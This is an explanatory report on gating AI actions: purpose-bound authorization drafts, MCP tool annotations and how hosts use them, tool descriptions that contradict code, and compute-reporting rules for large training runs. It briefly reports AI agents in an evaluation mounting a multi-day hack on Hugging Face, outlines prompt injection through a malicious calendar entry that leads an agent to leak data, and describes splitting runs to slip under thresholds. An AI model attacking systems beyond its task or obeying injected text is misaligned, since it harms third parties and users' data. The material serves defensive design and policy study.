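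The tests don't establish that the inputs are true. For example, the software takes the attestation result as an input and doesn't examine any evidence from a device. The enforcement domain and the sink are ordinary Python objects, although the draft's subtitle refers to hardware enforcement. Das acknowledges both limits and notes that a software library can't prove that it covers every route to an effect.

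The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hasn't endorsed the draft, despite its official appearance. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, these documents have no formal status and express only their authors' opinions. This one's file name begins with "draft-das", and as *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs* (2020) explains, a surname in that position typically marks an individual submission from outside any working group. Das signs as an independent inventor and has patent applications pending on parts of the design.

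### Inferring purpose from other records

In a companion draft, *Data-Purpose Laundering Prevention* (2026), Das addresses the weakest condition, purpose. If a gate only checks that the purpose field holds a permitted value, a caller can pass by writing that value, whatever the job's real purpose. Das proposes that the gate ignore the field and infer the purpose from records the caller can't change.

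In the example, a delivery company holds a customer's home address for one order. When the delivery service requests to send the address to a courier, the gate checks that the request comes from that service, that the order exists, that the address belongs to the order and that the courier is assigned to it. An advertising system that requests the address to estimate the customer's income can write "delivery" in the purpose field, but its identity, operation and destination are still wrong. In Das's tests, all 500 attempts to pass the gate by changing the purpose label failed.

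This is better than trusting the label, but it makes the gate depend on the records. As Das recognises, anyone who can alter the order or the courier assignment can make a false request pass. The gate also cannot stop an authorized courier from copying the address into another application.

A compute cluster could use the same method for some labels. It might admit a job as inference only if a register lists the model's hash as approved for serving and the job can't save new weights. The customer's own label would then hardly matter. But these records wouldn't show what a fine-tuning job is for unless somebody had examined the training data.

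Bhatia and Neuman (2026) explain in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* why intentions are hard to check this way. A system can predict whether an action will stay within its budget, and can confirm afterwards whether it did. It can only estimate whether the action is what the user wanted, because nobody can observe the user's intention, even after the event. User feedback is a poor substitute, partly because users may accept a result they didn't ask for.

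Bhatia and Neuman therefore recommend separating a definite pass or fail on the rules from an explicitly uncertain estimate of intent. The harder an action is to reverse, the more confidence the system should require. In Das's pseudocode, by contrast, a purpose mismatch leads to denial, just as an expired authorization does. Das allows for escalation and human review, but listing purpose beside expiry time in a descriptor can make the two look equally certain.

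*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes taking the purpose from the user's request instead of from the agent. Software turns the request into a certificate and uses it to narrow the agent's existing permissions. If the user asks for a summary, the agent can't export the document, even if the document contains instructions to do so. This protects an honest user from an unreliable agent, but it doesn't stop a customer from hiding a training run, because the customer also writes the request.

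### The same false label in both designs

Suppose both systems receive the 512-chip job with its false "inference" label, and neither checks the label against anything else. The platform with envelopes records the label and runs the job. Das's gate finds a valid account, a permitted job type and a current policy, so it authorizes the job, which runs there too. The digest doesn't expose the false label because it only proves that nobody changed the label after approval.

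The false label can do more damage at the gate than in an envelope, where it misleads whoever reads the record. At the gate, it results in a signed authorization, which other people and systems have more reason to trust.

A stricter decision procedure doesn't help a gate detect false descriptions. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires an authorization gate to return the same decision for the same inputs, without using an AI model. *Faramesh* (2026) limits the decision to permit, defer or deny, and doesn't infer any intent beyond what the action's record contains. These rules make decisions easier to audit and harder to influence with persuasive wording. But a customer who finds a false description that passes can expect it to pass again until someone changes the policy.

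A job can run with an incomplete envelope, whereas Das's gate refuses anything it can't verify. Refusing is safer if the action is dangerous, but it can also cause losses. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands excessive personal data, so a security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. If a gate refuses the 512-chip job at launch, the customer loses a place in the queue, but refusing to release the job's weights at the end wastes up to 36,864 chip-hours. An operator should therefore check whatever it can at launch, even if it also has a gate at the exit.

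The two designs could work together. Tallam suggests that future envelopes might carry references to separate permission documents. An operator could start by recording envelopes, compare them with what jobs did, and let a gate act only on the fields that proved reliable. The operator would learn how often honest users get a field wrong before a mistake could block their work.

An accurate job type can still fail to indicate danger. In July 2026, AI agents inside an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days, and a summary by Greenblatt (2026) says about 700 agents joined it. The job was correctly labeled "evaluation", so a gate that checked only the job type would have had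 no basis for refusing it. The harm came from individual actions the agents took after the job started.

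## Action labels on the tools that AI agents call

To stop individual actions, a gate needs a description of each action as well as of the job. AI agents act mainly by calling tools, which are functions that other software provides, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common standard for offering tools to agents. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

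In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and the host is the program that the user works in, such as a coding assistant. A call has four steps:

1. The host asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name and input format, usually with a description in ordinary English. It may add labels called tool annotations.
3. The AI model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the arguments, such as the name of the file to delete.
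4. The host forwards the call to the server, or asks the user for approval first.

The gate belongs at step 4, when the host has the labels and the arguments but the tool hasn't run yet. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require hosts to ask for approval.

### The four hints

Apart from a display title, MCP has four annotations, each of them true or false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines them as follows:

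| Hint | Meaning if true | What a host should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool can delete or overwrite things; "false" means that it only adds things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside things, as a web search does | True |

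The destructive and idempotent hints matter mainly for tools that aren't read-only. A tool that deletes a named file is destructive but idempotent, because deleting the same file twice does no more than deleting it once. A tool that posts comments on a public website is non-destructive, non-idempotent and open-world.

Under MCP's defaults, a host treats an unlabelled tool as the most dangerous kind. Bellovin's evil bit does the opposite, because a firewall lets through any packet without the mark. MCP's choice is safer, but a warning label then changes nothing for a host that follows the defaults, because the host already treats the tool as dangerous. Only a label that marks a tool as safer, such as "read-only", can change the host's decision, and a dishonest server has a strong incentive to supply one.

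Each label also has to cover every use of its tool. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (posting as SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a file manager that can both read and delete. Its accurate label is "destructive", so the host asks for approval even when the agent only needs to read. Under his draft proposal, the host could send the server the intended arguments before the call and get back labels for that use. This would avoid many unnecessary prompts, but the server would still write the labels. The host would also have to check that the actual call used the arguments the server had labelled, which is another case of binding.

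### The dispute over untrusted hints

In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers published *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, which recounts how the hints came about and what they are good for. The trust problem came up during review of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable" (the client is the part of the host that talks to servers). Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

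As a compromise, the developers called every annotation a hint and required hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each host decides how much weight to give a hint. The *Class ToolAnnotations* reference is stricter, and warns hosts never to use hints from untrusted servers to make decisions about tool use.

The compromise doesn't specify what makes a server trusted. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, while someone who installs an unknown server from the internet doesn't. But in practice, most hosts treat every installed server as trusted.

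The maintainers describe several uses for hints from a trusted server:

- A host can skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. This is the most common use.
- A host can safely retry a failed call if the tool is idempotent.
- A policy engine can combine hints with other evidence, for instance to block open-world tools in any session that has read private data.
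- Users could filter tools by label, though no host offered this in March 2026. The nearest equivalent is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on.

Hints can't stop a model from obeying malicious instructions in a document, or stop a server from deleting files with a tool it labelled "read-only". A guarantee requires network controls or a sandbox.

The maintainers also distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If a rule works only when the label is true, the label is a contract, and something stronger than an annotation has to enforce it. By this test, the most common use of hints is close to a contract, because when a host skips confirmation for a tool labeled read-only, the user's protection depends on that label being true. Spahr-Summers's objection therefore still applies wherever the host has no independent reason to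 trust the server.

Users disagree about how much action labels matter. MCP's maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents find confirmations annoying and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more labels than MCP has.

### Risk from combinations of tools

A tool that searches a user's email may be safe in one session and dangerous in another. The maintainers explain this with the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk of leaking data if it can read private information, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or a calendar entry, so an attacker who controls such text may be able to make the agent collect private data and send it away. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a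 tool that runs code.

Users often connect several servers at once. The author of one server can't know which others will be present, but the host can see them all. The host could record separately whether the session has read private data and whether it has read untrusted text. Once the session has read both, the host would hold any call that can send data out until the user approves it.

The four hints give such a host only part of the information it needs. None of them marks private data. The open-world hint can't distinguish a tool that fetches web pages from one that sends email, because it applies to both. The first brings in untrusted text, and the second can carry data out.

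Several draft proposals would fill these gaps. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group, led by Morrow and OpenAI's Robert Reichel, to compare them. One draft adds labels for trust and sensitivity. The group is also considering labels on a tool's results, which could be more precise than labels on the tool itself, because the same email search tool might return a newsletter or a password. As of late November 2026, Model Context Protocol's list of accepted proposals included none of the new annotations.

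Combinations of tool calls can also go wrong without an attacker. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and the total is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A gate would need to keep a running total to catch this, as it would for a training run split into several jobs.

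Even then, the agent might already have paid for the flight, unless the tools let it hold a booking without paying. No MCP hint shows whether a tool can do that or whether anyone can undo its effects.

The hints are also little help when a call gets no answer. Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice and the connection fails. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment worked, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may receive money for a payment it never made. The idempotent hint addresses only the first problem. To deal with all three, the agent needs a reliable way to find out what happened to the first attempt, and Trofimov and Novikov find no way to express this in the annotations.

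### How many tools carry labels

Trofimov and Novikov also counted the labels in use. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with an internet address, without calling any of the tools. Just over half of the servers (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The count excludes servers that run only on the user's own machine, and those servers may differ.

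A single publisher supplies 44,227 of these tools, or 45%, and sets all four hints on every one. The results therefore look very different without it:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Labelled read-only, with a destructive hint that therefore doesn't apply | 52.8% | 26.0% |
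| A destructive hint that applies, whether true or false | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Labelled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The publisher seems to use a template, so a tool can have a label even though nobody thought about that particular tool. The most common combination of hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when that publisher's tools are excluded.

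Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive hint that applies, but more than half of all tools carry the hint alongside a read-only label that makes it irrelevant. Among the remaining tools, about 27% have a destructive hint that applies, or about 16% if the largest publisher is excluded. For most of the others, a host would have to use the cautious default.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports much lower coverage in another survey, where only 325 of 1,856 tools (18%) used the annotations field. Coverage evidently depends heavily on which servers a survey includes.

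Neither survey shows how many labels are accurate. The census counts about 3,000 tools labeled destructive, but it can't count destructive tools without that label, because it examined only the labels, not the code.

### Whether descriptions match the code

The best large study of accuracy, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared the information a model receives about a tool (its name, input format and description) with the tool's code. It didn't test the four hints. Its error rate doesn't show how often hints are wrong, because a tool with an accurate description can have a false hint, and vice versa.

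They represent a tool as a pair T = (D, C), where D is the description and C is the code. Φ stands for what the tool does, and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or uploaded data. For each of these, they compare what the description claims with what the code does. A description is inconsistent with the code if:

DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A description fails if the function it claims differs from the real one, or if the code has an effect that the description doesn't disclose. The second condition doesn't penalize a description for warning of an effect that never occurs. This suits a gate, because an unnecessary warning causes at most an extra prompt, while a missing one can leave the user unprotected.

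Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with variations on a tool that searches local files by name:

| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | The tool also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | The description promises a cloud search too, but the tool searches only local files |
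| Misclaimed function | Φ_claim and Φ_act have nothing in common | The tool deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | The description doesn't determine a single Φ_claim | The description is just "Process local files" |
| Excessive resource use | An undeclared effect costs more than a set threshold | The tool first indexes the whole disk |
| Changed state | An undeclared effect changes the system | The tool opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
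| Leaked data | An undeclared effect sends sensitive data out | The tool uploads the search term |

To find these cases, the researchers built a program called DCIChecker. It starts from the function that the tool runs, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and records sensitive operations such as uploads. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice with the description and the code, once to check whether they are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, it prompts the model a third time to weigh the two explanations.

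The wording of the prompt greatly affects the results. The researchers checked 400 real tools by hand and found 197 inconsistent ones. The first prompt alone caught only 47% of these. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full method caught 97.5%, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and flagged 1,907 of them (9.93%) as inconsistent. Some tools had no description to compare, and the rate was 11.20% among the 17,030 that the program could check. Sixty percent of the inconsistent tools came from 8% of the servers.

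The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Half of the 400 hand-checked tools were ones that DCIChecker had flagged, but it flagged only about a ninth of the tools it checked overall. Among the 200 it had passed as consistent, 5 were in fact inconsistent, or 2.5%. If the same share holds for all 15,123 tools that it passed, it missed about 380. After removing the 4% of alarms that were false, the corrected rate is:

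(0.96 × 1,907 + 0.025 × 15,123) / 17,030 ≈ 13%

On the same assumption, DCIChecker catches about 83% of inconsistent tools, not 97.5%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five missed cases, but it shows how a balanced test sample can make a checker look better than it will be in use.

Not all of these errors matter to a gate. Overclaiming is the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and many of those tools simply do less than their descriptions say. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of cases, or just under 3% of the tools that DCIChecker could check. One tool is described as converting a local PDF file, but it uploads the file to an outside service. Another is described as only echoing a message, but it adds a secret key to the reply.

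Overclaiming in a tool's description can be dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code contains no approval step. A host that relied on the description might not ask for approval itself, and the order would then be submitted without the user's approval.

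A host could run a checker like this before it accepts a server, and extend it to compare the hints with the code. This would work best for a server that runs on the user's machine, where the host can record a digest of the code and refuse any later version it hasn't checked. With a remote server, the host normally can't see the code, and the operator can change it after the check.

### How host programs use the labels

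A truthful label protects the user only if some program acts on it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 popular open-source hosts, using AI agents to trace what happens to an ordinary tool call under default settings. Twenty-five are applications, and 16 are development kits that programmers use to build their own agents. The hosts fall into four groups:

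- Thirty-two have no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all of the development kits.
- Seven ask the user before ordinary calls.
- One, Qwen Code, lets an AI model decide.
- One, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, decides from the annotations.

Codex CLI skips the prompt if a tool is labeled "non-destructive" and either "read-only" or "closed-world". VS Code, one of the seven hosts that ask, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. A destructive label made a difference only in Codex CLI and Qwen Code. The other hosts either would have asked anyway or ignored the label.

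The server can also ask the user to confirm an action, using a feature called elicitation that sends the question through the host. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 70% of destructive tools have neither a server-side confirmation nor a destructive label, and another 20% have the label but no confirmation.

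Another 9% have a confirmation step that the model can complete by itself, for example by setting an argument called "confirm" to true. This may catch a mistake, but it doesn't involve a person.

Server and host developers often expect each other to handle user confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers assume that hosts will handle it. A database server in the registry requests confirmation before deleting a database, but goes ahead if the host can't pass the request on to the user. Several popular hosts neither pass on such requests nor request confirmation themselves, so on those hosts the server deletes the database without anyone's approval.

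To measure the combined effect, Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools with each host. The tool would run without human approval in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications and in 74.9% of the pairs across all 41 hosts.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of hosts. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share for applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. This implies the seven leave almost no destructive calls unapproved by default, although the researchers had to rely on documentation for them. The figures also count pairs of hosts and tools, not how often people use them.

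### Fewer unapproved calls, more prompts

Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if developers changed the defaults. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the researchers' search program wrongly flagged as destructive.

| Default | Destructive pairs without approval | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user has to answer |
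|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the label is "read-only" or "non-destructive" | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user answers the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Passing on questions from tools helps little, because most destructive tools never send one. The large improvement comes when hosts follow the specification's default and treat an unlabelled tool as dangerous. This follows the computer security principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. Under this principle, a component refuses or asks if it can't establish that an action is allowed.

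The remaining 5.4% is destructive tools that are labeled as safe and have no confirmation on the server's side. The host relies on the label and doesn't ask the user to confirm. Once every host follows this rule, the user's choice of host no longer matters, and the share is also 5.4% across all 41 hosts.

Some of those labels may have been chosen in good faith. MCP defines a tool that only adds things as non-destructive, so a developer could honestly give that label to a tool that sends messages. Yao and colleagues count the same tool as destructive because nobody can take the message back. The AI models that classified the tools also tended to be strict. Two people reviewed 60 of the classifications and disagreed with the models on five, each time judging the action to be reversible or harmless.

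However, the 5.4% figure covers only tools that the search program flagged, mostly because of words like "delete" or "send" in their names. In 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full, the program failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools. Accounting for such unflagged tools raises the share across all hosts to at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the calculation assumes that any tool the program missed entirely has no label, so the host would ask about it.

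A stricter host could skip the prompt only for tools labeled read-only. It would then prompt for destructive tools falsely labeled non-destructive, but also for many harmless tools.

The main drawback of this approach is the extra prompts. Under the new default, users would have to answer one in 82.6% of the pairs with harmless flagged tools, up from 32.5%. People who constantly approve harmless actions are likely to stop reading the prompts. Yao and colleagues measured whether a person has to approve a call, not whether that person pays attention, so the real benefit may be smaller than the measured drop from 60.7% to 5.4%.

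Moving the fail-safe rule to the server has a different drawback. If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer from the user, no destructive call would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the destructive pairs would end in a refusal because most hosts can't pass the question to the user. Some servers would refuse even after the user had approved the call in the host, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP should let a host declare that it gets human approval itself, but the server would then have to rely on that declaration.

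Better labels would reduce the number of prompts. Server developers have little reason to write them because most hosts ignore them. If hosts prompted users about every unlabelled tool, a developer whose users complained could fix the problem by adding accurate labels.

The same developer could also fix it by adding false labels. Yao and colleagues measured the 5.4% when a false label gained a developer almost nothing. That rate would probably rise if labeling a tool "non-destructive" became the way to avoid a prompt in every host, so hosts would need to check that the labels are true.

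### A tool that starts a compute job

Even accurate hints wouldn't help a gate with the 512-chip job. Suppose an agent has a tool that runs a fixed fine-tuning program on the company's own cluster and saves the new weights in a new file. The tool creates a file, so it isn't read-only. But it deletes nothing and contacts nothing outside the cluster, so "non-destructive" and "closed-world" are reasonable labels. With those labels, Codex CLI's default rule would let the agent start the job without asking anyone, even though the job can use up to 36,864 chip-hours.

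Model Context Protocol's hints describe whether a tool changes data or contacts the outside world. They don't indicate how much computing an action needs or whether it trains a model. An inference tool could use many chips and still count as read-only, because the protocol's definition of a read-only tool explicitly permits the use of computing resources.

An operator could add this information in a custom field, which MCP allows. Ordinary hosts would ignore a field they don't recognise, but a company that runs both the server and the host could make its own host read it. Morrow's proposal mentions, as a possible later addition, cost estimates that depend on the arguments.

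The arguments in a tool call are more useful to a gate than any of these labels. If the tool takes the number of chips and hours as inputs, the gate can read "512" and "72" and compare them with its limits. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server mark such inputs so that the host copies them into the header of the web request, where a gateway can read them without opening the rest of the message. If the server passes the same two numbers to the scheduler, the job can't exceed them.

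## Reporting rules for large training runs

Chips and hours are among the few things a gate can read reliably from a request. Several governments have written rules about large amounts of computing, mostly using two descriptors, the type of work (training) and the amount of computing. The developer or its cloud provider reports both, so a legal report is a declaration. A gate checks one job at a time, while most of these rules add up all the computing that went into one model, which can take hundreds of jobs.

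### Executive Order 14110 and the cloud proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government and to disclose how they managed cybersecurity and risk. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). According to Heim and colleagues, companies also had to report clusters with a fast network and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 chips like those in the 512-chip job.

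That job performs about 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/1,900 of the main threshold but more than half of the biological one. Its ceiling of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP is above the biological threshold. If the customer were training a model on genomes, a cloud provider couldn't tell from the chips and hours alone whether the order applied. It would also need a third descriptor, the kind of data, which it can't normally see.

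In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a second declaration, to be made by the cloud provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US providers to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes fine-tuning. The department left the technical conditions, such as a FLOP threshold, to later rules.

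Each report would identify the customer and its owners and include payment details and IP addresses. It would also state the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. The provider would certify that the report was true and complete, and would have 15 days to correct any error it discovered.

The report was due within 15 days of the deal, or of the provider learning about it. A provider that signed a contract months ahead would report before the training began. The proposal would have given the government a record of the run, but it didn't make the provider wait for an answer before starting. A provider could sign the contract and start the run on the same day.

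A single check at the start isn't enough, as one of the department's examples shows. A US company agrees to train a model that doesn't meet the conditions. After training starts, the company changes the procedure or learns more about the model, and now has reason to believe the model will meet them. The deal becomes reportable at that point, even though the original description was honest.

The proposal also defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something was true, which the department could infer from a provider's deliberate effort to avoid the facts. A provider that accepted a plausible "inference" label might be safe, but it might be liable if it ignored obvious signs of training. The maximum civil penalty for false statements was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the maximum for a $100 million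 computing contract would be $200 million. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The proposal never became a rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The plan to make providers identify foreign customers also rested on a 2021 order, but it hasn't advanced either. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after the consultation closed in April 2024. The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

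ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the rules' goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but predicted that they would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier version thought that skilled attackers would get around the identity checks. The idea still has supporters in Congress, where a draft House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (January 2026), would order the Commerce Department to write similar rules.

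The US did adopt a different control on cloud computing in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip export limits by renting the chips in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there. This works more like a gate, because the data centre needs permission first. But the licence covers supplying compute to a customer, not each job, so a false customer identity would matter more than a false "inference" label.

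### What developers have to declare in December 2026

The main rules for developers differ in what they count and when they require a report:

| Rule | Who declares, and to whom | When | Which models | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, to the European Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will cross it | Above 10^25 FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
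| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the public and the state's emergency office | By the model's release, and after serious incidents | Above 10^26 FLOP | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer, to a new state office | Within 72 hours of a serious incident, among other duties | Above 10^26 FLOP | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
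| US framework of June 2026 | The developer, to the federal government, if it chooses to take part | Before release | Set by a classified benchmark | No special penalty, but lying to a federal agency is a crime |

None of them requires a developer to declare each job before it runs.

The EU's rule comes closest to requiring advance notice. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP brings duties such as safety evaluations. Developers plan their computing long before a large run, so they can often predict that a model will cross this threshold, and the two-week notification deadline starts when they know. They must also keep technical documentation that includes training compute and time, and hand it over on request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests.

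The EU's training total for a model includes all computing used to improve it before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (text that one model writes so that another can learn from it). Producing that text is inference, so a job could be accurately labeled "inference" even though its FLOP count toward a training total.

The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 give developers two ways to estimate the total. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time and the utilisation, as in the 512-chip example. The other uses the size of the model and the amount of text. If N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in training, the total is:

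C ≈ 6ND

The factor of 6 comes from the three matrix multiplications in training, each of which takes about two operations per weight per token. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, for a run that used 1.1 × 10^25.

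California's law uses compute only to decide which developers it covers. Those developers must publish information about a new model by the time they release it, but they don't have to report how much compute they used. Rahman notes that the law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, a $1 million penalty is a small deterrent compared with a penalty of twice the contract's value.

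The federal framework doesn't count compute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order behind it, signed on 2 June 2026, as a sign that the administration has little appetite for regulating AI. The law firm Linklaters says that the order bans mandatory approval before release, and that the National Security Agency's test for which models it covers is classified. A developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model qualifies. Linklaters also warns that the framework may not stay voluntary, because an executive order is easy to revise or repeal. The framework applies to finished models before their release, which is too late for a gate on compute jobs to prevent the training.

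Ansari finds that governments in the EU, the US and the UK share the weakness of relying on compute figures that companies report. As of April 2026, none of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find unreported runs.

### What a cloud provider can check

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers do this checking, much as banks help governments look for money laundering. A provider's billing records already show chips and hours, and the provider can also tell a good deal about the type of work. In 2024, the largest training runs used tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. The researchers interviewed six commercial providers and learned that companies often already collect such data to improve their services.

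The provider would record what known workloads look like on each kind of cluster that could train a frontier model, and could then check customers' declarations against those records. Classifiers have done well at this in research, but even a 5% error rate could be too high if every false alarm reached a regulator.

A provider could also refuse to supply the chips for a very large run until the customer proved that it had notified the government. The provider would then catch a developer that skipped the legally required report, but a false report would still get through unless the provider compared it with the customer's request. None of the rules in the table requires providers to do any of this.

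The privacy argument is that a provider can estimate the type and amount of computing without looking at the customer's code or data. Only a few customers train models on this scale, so most people's workloads would receive no attention. The provider could also keep detailed records to itself and contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

This is convincing for the amount of computing, because invoices already list chips and hours, but less so for the type of work, which requires closer monitoring. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some detailed readings could reveal information about a customer's data. Privacy law may also prevent a provider from reusing personal data that it collected for another purpose. European courts have struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US, and foreign customers may not want an American company to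 report on them to the US government. If only one country adopts such a scheme, some customers will move their work elsewhere.

Small companies might find the requirements harder to meet than the largest cloud providers would. The researchers think a high threshold would limit this problem, since it would exempt most customers. But a high threshold also makes it easier to hide a large run among smaller jobs.

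### Splitting a run

The 512-chip job is about 1/190 of the EU's threshold and 1/1,900 of California's, so a gate can infer almost nothing about the model from a "below threshold" label on the job. If the customer ran the same job repeatedly, saving the weights each time, the total would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP after about 19 months. Passing California's 10^26 would take more than 15 years, but 57 such allocations working together could do it in about 100 days.

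Splitting a run makes a false report harder to detect, but it doesn't change the developer's legal duty in the EU or California, because both count the total compute used for the model. Banks face a similar problem when criminals divide a large payment into small ones, which is called structuring.

Heim and colleagues argue that high thresholds make splitting impractical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next model among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have enough chips.

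A run of size C must be split among more than C/T providers to stay below a threshold T at every one of them. This makes splitting difficult for a run ten times above the threshold, but much easier for one only slightly above it. For example, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP needs only two providers to stay below 10^26 at both.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, therefore propose adding up the jobs. Their method has four steps:

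1. The provider asks each customer what a job is for, and accepts the answer if it is "training".
2. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training".
3. The provider adds up the customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that run one after another and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data.
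4. If the combined compute or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer's work.

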